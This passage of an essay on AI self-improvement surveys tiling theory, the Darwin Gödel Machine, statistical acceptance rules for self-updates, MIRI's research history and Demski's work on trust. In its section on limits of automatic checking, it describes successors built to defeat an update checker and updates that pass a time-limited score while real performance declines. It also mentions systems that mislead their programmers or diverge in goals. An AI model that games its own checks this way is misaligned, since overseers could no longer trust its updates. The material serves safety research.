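3. That probability is therefore at least X₀ at every later time. Since failure is permanent, the chance of never failing is also at least X₀.

For example, an AI that starts at 0.99 might have a 1% chance of falling to 0 and a 99% chance of rising to 1. Its expected score is still 0.99, so the rule allows the step. Once the score reaches 1, it cannot rise any higher to offset a possible fall, so the rule forbids any further risk. An AI that took a fixed risk at every rewrite would therefore eventually break the rule.

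Fallenstein objected that this mostly restates the goal, because it describes a process without an independent risk at each step but doesn't explain how to build one. Steinhardt thought the restatement was useful because it suggests how an agent could decide whether to act. The agent could use a single number to represent both the danger to humanity and its own ignorance of the world and of human wishes, and act only if it did not expect that number to rise. This rule would let it take a small risk to learn something that would reduce later risks.

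Yudkowsky asked where the guarantees at each step would come from. Test results support a prediction only if future cases resemble the tested ones, and he thought that every change of context would break the guarantee. Steinhardt replied that some statistical tests do not require independent cases drawn from one unchanging source. He was right, but each test still needs an assumption connecting its data to the situations that matter. Fallenstein later gave an extreme example. An AI's distant descendant might have whole solar systems of computers, and its designers would want to know that it would not run simulations that happened to contain suffering beings.

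### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with tests in *Darwin Gödel Machine* because they considered it impossible in practice to prove a benefit for most changes to an AI system.

Their system begins with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. At each step the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents that score well and have produced few new agents. The chosen agent studies records of its test attempts, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system tests each new agent on ten tasks, then tests the stronger ones on more. Over 80 steps, the best score rose from 20% to 50% on a subset of SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks. On Polyglot, which covers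 several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

A new agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it doesn't outperform its parent. Zhang and colleagues kept weaker agents because they sometimes led to better ones later, and versions of the system without the archive did worse. This works because mistakes do little harm when bad agents run inside a sandbox and older agents remain available, whereas Yudkowsky was concerned with mistakes that nobody could undo.

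The agents also could not change the underlying language model or the program that maintained the archive and chose the parents. That program was fixed, much like the outer program in Milawa. The run had 80 steps, so no agent could result from more than 80 successive rewrites, which is closer to Christiano's "tens" than to a billion.

Later systems have kept the tests and varied how they search for changes. Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, trained a simple predictor to rank proposed edits before running them. With GPT-4o, the resulting agents solved 87.0% of coding problems that the search had not used, compared with 81.2% for the starting agent, though these problems came from the same benchmark as those used in the search. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, concluded that practical systems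 have replaced the Gödel machine's guarantees with statistical approximations, and that even the most sophisticated still depend on benchmarks and criteria that people supply.

### A budget for mistakes

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, limit the chance of *ever* accepting an update that fails to improve the system. In the first version, released in October 2025 and later revised, the user picks a total error budget, such as 5%, and divides it among all future attempts. One schedule gives attempt k a share of 0.05/[k(k + 1)]. The first attempt gets 2.5%, the second about 0.83% and the third about 0.42%, and the shares add up to only 5% even if the attempts never end. The acceptance rule itself makes the risks shrink, whereas Sinick had hoped that they would shrink as AI developed.

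The test for each attempt can use a method related to Steinhardt's martingales. An imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets on each task that the new version will beat the old one. If the new version is no better on average, the gambler cannot expect to make money and has at most a 2.5% chance of ever reaching 40 dollars. The system accepts the first update only if the gambler reaches that amount. Later attempts get smaller shares of the budget, so the gambler must reach a larger amount.

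In one experiment, Wu and colleagues ran 2,000 trials of 40 rounds each in which the system adjusted a setting in a numerical integration program. When the system accepted any change that looked good on eight test tasks, 76.5% of the trials included at least one update that brought no improvement. With the error budget, none did, and the final success rate rose slightly, from 75.8% to 77.7%, but this took about 8.9 times as many evaluations. A simpler rule that allowed a 5% error rate on every attempt also led to no mistaken updates and took fewer evaluations.

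In simulations with artificial data, the budget reduced the share of trials with a mistaken update to 0.15–0.20%, compared with 3.35–3.95% for the simpler rule. Almost all the mistakes it prevented were changes that made no difference, and it missed useful changes more often than the simpler rule did. In one calculation, the stricter standard of evidence at the tenth attempt reduced the chance of detecting a modest improvement from 28.7% to 4.6%. But the system can compensate by collecting more evidence, unlike the 2013 agents with their weakening theories.

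Wu and colleagues also tried the method on an image classifier. The system accepted the first update, which raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points on 25,000 test draws. It rejected the second, which had looked slightly better during development but showed no gain in the test. These two attempts show that the procedure can run on a learned system, but they provide little evidence about its error rate over a long series of updates.

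The guarantee covers the average score on a chosen set of tasks, not whether the system keeps its goals. If the greenhouse AI is scored on the share of plants alive each week, an update might raise its average score but also make it open the vents on the coldest night of the decade and kill every plant. A successor whose only goal was a high test score could also pass. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that their method does not limit rare catastrophic losses or correct a badly chosen objective. The method also needs a new justification when conditions change, which was Yudkowsky's objection in 2013.

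Other statistical work has changed the definition of a bad update or limited what the system may become. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) counts an update as unacceptable only if it lowers the expected score by at least a chosen margin. This tolerates harmless noise, but small losses can add up. With a one-point margin, fifty updates that each lower the score by half a percentage point would all be acceptable, but together they would lower it by 25 points. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) concerns guarantees that a system will learn well from enough examples, whatever their source. These guarantees survive self-modification only if the models the system can turn itself into have a fixed limit on their complexity. The proposed rule therefore requires each update to do better on test data by some margin and to stay under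 a complexity cap.

### Limits on automatic checking

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no fully automatic checker can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. Such a checker would always have to finish with a yes or a no and be right about all possible programs, including ones that run for an unlimited time and ones that contain a copy of the checker.

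The proof constructs a successor that makes the checker's verdict wrong. Suppose the current agent fails a task, and a proposed successor runs the checker on itself. If the checker accepts the successor, the successor fails the task too, so the checker has approved something that is no better. If the checker rejects it, the successor succeeds, so the checker has missed an improvement. Moser and colleagues showed that a similar construction defeats a program that only has to find one improvement among many proposals. Random choices do not help a checker that must be right at least two thirds of the time on every case, and keeping the checker secret only makes such a successor harder to find. The theorems do not cover checks that involve human judgment.

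This limit differs from the Löbian obstacle, although both involve self-reference. The theorem is about undecidability, which Fallenstein had said was not the problem. It is also compatible with Steinhardt's approach, since a checker can avoid every false approval if it is allowed to reject some good updates. A checker that requires a proof does this, but it misses infinitely many real improvements.

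The impossibility disappears when the score counts only what a program does within a fixed time and the checker considers a limited number of proposals. The checker can then run each proposal up to the time limit and compare the scores. The trick then fails because the checker takes longer than the limit, so a successor that runs the checker cannot finish in time. Practical systems with timeouts and finitely many candidates meet these conditions.

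But a checker that is always right about the limited score can still approve a long decline. Suppose an agent solves 20 tasks, all too slowly to count toward the limited score, so its limited score is 0 and its true score is 20. Each update makes the agent solve one task quickly and stop solving another. After ten updates, the limited score has risen to 10 and the true score has fallen to 10. By its own measure, the checker was right to accept every update. No update had to deceive the checker or refer to it. Moser and colleagues recommended occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss. They left open how quickly the true score could fall if the program proposing the updates adapted to the timing of these longer checks.

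## Whether the theory applies to learned systems, and what became of the work at MIRI

The Darwin Gödel Machine and the systems that followed it run on trained language models, which have little in common with the proof-based agents of 2013. Sinick had doubted that work on one of so many possible models of AI would be relevant, but the work could still be useful if its mathematical ideas carried over to other designs. In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017), Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, considered how likely that was.

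### Dewey's review

Highly reliable agent design was MIRI's attempt at a complete and principled account of reasoning and decision-making. Tiling belonged to the part about smarter successors. Other parts dealt with decision theory, logical uncertainty, and how an agent should learn about a world it is part of.

Dewey and his colleagues spent over 100 hours trying to write down a detailed case for this research, then settled on a simple one. The case is that people may be unable to intervene once an AI becomes capable enough, and that designers who lack a satisfying account of how the AI should reason will make many mistakes, even minor ones of which could be catastrophic. It rests on the value of basic understanding and doesn't depend on the Löbian obstacle or any other particular problem.

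Dewey agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying, but he gave only about a 25% chance that MIRI's would apply to the first advanced AI systems. AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, was already close to what MIRI wanted, yet Dewey had found no case of anyone using such a description to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he considered inspiration a much weaker benefit. A neural network that learns to predict its inputs might in theory count as an approximate ideal reasoner, but describing it that way might not help anyone understand how it works or fails.

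Dewey also expected a very promising theory to have won over more AI researchers. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its own technical advisers to review five of MIRI's papers, and the reviews suggested that the research had little potential to reduce risk compared with other technical work. Dewey doubted that poor communication explained this, because the reviewers had generally described the papers accurately and some found one of them novel and impressive. He saw a possible counterexample in MIRI's decision theory, which he thought was good philosophy although few professional philosophers had taken it up. But he could point to philosophers who had studied that work seriously and thought well of it, and he knew of no comparable group of AI researchers.

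Given these doubts, he thought that if the research matured and little other alignment research took place, it would have about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI. He lowered this to about 10% after taking other alignment research into account. Neither figure includes the chance that MIRI's research would never mature.

The alternative that most impressed Dewey drew heavily on Christiano's ideas. Developers would train an AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, so a very harmful decision would have to come from a series of steps that people endorsed. The AI would not need to copy human judgment perfectly, since even a vague understanding of people is enough to guess that they would not approve of being killed. He also expected early systems to fail in ways that would show researchers where they needed more theory, though he conceded that some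 failures would appear only in very capable systems.

One commenter worried that Christiano's approach looked better only because fewer people had examined it. Christiano replied that it was concrete enough to criticise, since he was already writing code, and that MIRI's theories faced many of the same problems. Logical inductors, for example, can be unreliable in ways similar to machine-learning systems. He added that these shared problems would be good news for the general relevance of MIRI's research.

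Dewey wanted enough of the work to continue for people to find out whether he was wrong, since other funders and researchers were likely to neglect it. He thought MIRI was about the right size for that, and was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

### Soares's reply

Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, called Dewey's account of the case decent but changed the claim about mistakes. He worried about early choices that look small but later make a system extremely hard to align. He compared them to the decision in the early 1970s about how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which still causes security flaws. He did not think a general AI's code had to be free of bugs or proven safe. He thought a system with a serious design flaw would most likely not work at all.

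According to Soares, MIRI chose basic problems because solving them should make many failures easier to address, including ones nobody had foreseen. Any system that reasons realistically about the physical world has to cope with logical uncertainty, so a good theory of it should help designers understand what such a system is doing. He hoped such a theory would be useful in the way Bayesian probability already was in machine learning. He thought AIXI had had little influence partly because it combined ideas the field was already using.

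Dewey asked which failures he had in mind. A later comment from MIRI's side gave examples, including a system whose goal matches its designers' while it is weak but diverges as it becomes more capable, and a system that has a reason to mislead its programmers.

This argument supports research on logical uncertainty better than it supports research on the Löbian obstacle. Every learned system has to reach conclusions with limited computing time, but only agents that rely on proofs face the obstacle in its original form. Soares's remark about proven safety also fits poorly with the idea that a self-modifying AI would need something like a proof before each dangerous change.

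### MIRI's changes of direction

According to the 2024 strategy update by Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, MIRI concentrated from 2013 on agent foundations, the programme that included highly reliable agent design, and on giving the young alignment field outside MIRI a good start. In its research agenda, MIRI had justified the work on agent foundations by arguing that nobody could safely delegate it to machines.

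From 2017 to 2020 MIRI focused mainly on a new, engineering-heavy set of research directions. Bourgon did not explain this change, but he quoted Soares's verdict of December 2020 that the new research had "largely failed", meaning that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue it as their main work. This verdict did not cover tiling. MIRI continued to support its agent foundations team on a small scale and did not try to expand it.

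In 2023 MIRI turned towards policy and public communication, which it announced as its top priority in 2024. It explained in its newsletter that it had become more pessimistic about humanity solving the alignment problem in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt frontier AI development. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and made them think it more plausible that people could build dangerous general AI with few or no new algorithmic ideas. In a poll that autumn, MIRI's researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until such AI arrived. Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, disagreed with the new priorities and thought research was still what MIRI could do best.

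The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. According to MIRI, Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would yield significant results "within the relevant timeframes". MIRI praised the team's work and had considered giving the team a different focus or hosting it as an independent group with its own funding. Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" it.

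MIRI's stated reason was therefore a lack of time. This does not imply that MIRI agreed with the critics, since a correct and relevant theory can still take thirty years to finish. MIRI did not adopt Christiano's view that people could leave the problem to capable AI, or Dewey's view that other alignment research looked more promising. It was more pessimistic than either about the alternatives, and thought most alignment research avoided the main difficulties.

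Time seems to have been only one consideration. A commenter asked why MIRI, which wanted a long halt to AI development, would drop the kind of research that a halt would make time for. Someone replying from MIRI's side said that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations "in particular" to keep supporting it. The respondent did not explain why the leaders had less hope in this research than in other kinds.

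The shortage of time also strengthened Dewey's objection. He had written that MIRI's theory was especially unlikely to apply if advanced AI came soon, because such AI would probably resemble the machine learning of the day. By 2023, many MIRI researchers expected advanced AI to come soon. The critics were right about what kind of AI would come first, but the record does not show whether the theory would have been useful with more time.

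### Demski's move from proof to probability

Demski kept working on tiling after he left. In *Seeking Collaborators*, a late 2024 call for people to join his project, he wrote that he knew of no other past tiling researcher who was still working on it. He had broadened the question to when one intelligence can trust another. This covers people deciding whether to trust an AI, and an AI deciding whether to let people correct it.

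MIRI started with logic because it had tools for self-reference that probability theory at first lacked. MIRI researchers later developed "reflective oracles", which let a probabilistic agent reason about agents like itself. But the oracles do this by letting a computation look ahead to the result of any computation, including itself. An agent that can foresee everything its successor will do does not need the kind of trust that the Vingean principle is about.

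Demski therefore turned to logical induction, the method MIRI published in 2016, which treats probabilities as market prices. Programs called traders buy and sell tickets for mathematical sentences. Each ticket has a price between 0 and 1, and is worth 1 if its sentence is true.

According to an older argument for the laws of probability, a rational agent should never accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. That standard is too strict for an agent with limited computing time, because a bookmaker who has worked out more consequences of the same facts can always find such bets. Demski and colleagues explain that logical induction requires only that an agent not be *easy* to exploit, meaning that no trader that runs in a reasonable time can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

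Trust between two such reasoners could develop as follows.

1. A logical inductor does not need the general guarantee that a proof-based agent needs. It can put a price on each claim and treat the other reasoner's price as evidence.
2. Suppose the other reasoner's prices keep turning out to be more accurate. A trader can then make money by copying them, and its trades move the first reasoner's prices in the same direction.
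3. The first reasoner comes to defer to the second on claims of that sort. If the second starts making mistakes, traders can profit by betting against it, and the trust declines.

In the greenhouse example, A1 might put a price of 0.95 on the plants' survival because its successor does, and lower it after a bad winter. This resembles the trust based on track record that Christiano described in 2014. It has a similar weakness, because the traders learn from claims that are eventually settled, and a good record on those may not carry over to questions nobody can check. An inductor's early prices can also be almost anything.

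Morgan Rogers, who had proposed a different way around the obstacle, wanted an agent to test by experience whether its logic leads to true conclusions, and to change how it reasons when the logic fails. Demski answered that rejecting logic as the basis of an agent's decisions is a legitimate response to the obstacle. Rogers did not think logical induction went far enough. A logical inductor can discover that its logic is unsound only by noticing that it believes a contradiction, and even then it can only keep revising its confidence in its axioms.

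When a commenter on *Seeking Collaborators* asked how important the obstacle was, Demski replied that he had "lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling". Results based on probability seemed strong enough to him, and their solutions looked less suspicious. He also preferred proving safety properties of a whole system to proving that every action is safe. He thought reasoning like Löb's might still matter for cooperation between agents, though he hoped to replace Löb's theorem there with a related result, Payor's lemma.

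The commenter suggested studying AI whose basic learning algorithm stays fixed, as in current deep learning, to avoid the extra difficulty of full self-improvement. The reply was that nobody knows how to rule out that such a system contains an agent with its own views on improving itself. This is perhaps the most direct argument for applying tiling research to learned systems, but it concerns goals that nobody wrote down. Demski thought that researchers might fully solve tiling for agents with precisely specified values and still learn little about when people can trust AI.

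### Tiling results since 2025

The 2025 theorems of Demski and colleagues apply to agents that use updateless decision theory. Such an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face. In the simplest version, the agent chooses a complete plan for all situations at once. It then has no reason to modify itself, but only because it has already made every decision, so we can learn little about trust from the result.

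Another version makes each decision separately. Suppose the agent considers rewiring itself today to force itself to open the greenhouse vents in January.

1. The theorem assumes that results depend on what the agent does and not on how it came to do it. Rewiring itself is therefore worth exactly as much as leaving itself alone and opening the vents anyway.
2. Opening the vents cannot be worth more than the best action available in January.
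3. The agent knows that it will use the same decision rule in January, and expects that rule to find the best action, though it does not know which action that will be.
4. It therefore expects to do at least as well by leaving itself alone.

The third step fails if the agent's separate decisions are not coordinated. Demski and colleagues describe an agent that twice chooses between a red and a green button, and forgets the first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for one of each. If it thinks the chance that it chose green the first time is below one in three, it will choose red, even though two greens would be better. The theorem assumes that problems like this do not arise.

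It also assumes that the agent can judge the value of its future choice as accurately as if it already knew what it would choose. Demski and colleagues compared this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and admitted that the assumption almost violates the Vingean principle. In addition, each modification can change only one future decision. The result avoids Löb's theorem, but it assumes much of the self-trust it was supposed to explain.

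Demski made what he called an incremental improvement in a second paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025). According to his *Understanding Trust Project Update* of January 2026, the first paper treated self-modification as a special kind of action whose effects were certain. In the second, any action might disrupt the agent's computation, and the agent has to estimate the probability of this.

An unsigned paper, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, weakens the assumption about future choices. If the other assumptions hold, the agent's preference for modifying itself can be no larger than its error in judging the value of those choices. Under further conditions, the average error shrinks towards zero as the agent learns, but occasional large errors remain possible. An agent that made an error of size 1 in rounds 1, 10, 100 and so on would never stop making errors, yet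 its average error after a million rounds would be only 0.000007.

One version of the result also requires the agent to keep trying every combination of ordinary actions, though less and less often. That would be dangerous wherever a single mistake is irreversible. For example, the greenhouse AI would eventually have to try opening the vents on a freezing night.

Demski has since put less emphasis on perfecting decision theory and tried to model something closer to what happens at leading AI companies. On MATS's *Abram Demski* page, written for applicants to a research mentoring programme, he proposes modelling human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and AI progress as another, and asks when the first should trust the second. He hopes the answer will eventually lead to advice for engineers working on language models.

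### The 2026 exchange

In August 2026 Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, published *What just happened?*, a critical history of the field. He argued that the field had advanced AI's capabilities much more than its safety, and he wanted more basic scientific work such as agent foundations.

Wei Dai objected that MIRI's strategy had been poor, since it had planned for years to build a self-improving AI with a small team. Ngo suspected this overstated MIRI's intentions. He also thought such a plan would at least have failed gracefully, because its first step was to solve agent foundations rather than to spend heavily on systems that nobody understood. If MIRI did intend to build the first powerful AI itself, it could have chosen a design that suited its theory. It lost that option when other organisations took the lead with neural networks.

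Another commenter asked why Ngo thought so highly of work such as Löbian cooperation, in which two programs that can read each other's code use Löb's theorem to prove that both will cooperate. The commenter argued that intelligence might be too complicated for theories like those in physics, and that studying human intelligence seemed more relevant. Ngo replied that people could have said the same about physics before Newton or about life before Darwin. He said a subject may look messy only because nobody understands it yet, though he accepted that this is not true of every field. His examples are all fields in which a theory succeeded, so they do little to show whether research on tiling was leading to a successful theory.

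A third commenter, who had joined the field very early, said that the paper on Löbian cooperation cited them for its main result. They did not think agent foundations had much connection to aligning the AI that companies were now building. They called it an "extremely fun field of math/philosophy" and left others to decide whether it deserved money or prestige.
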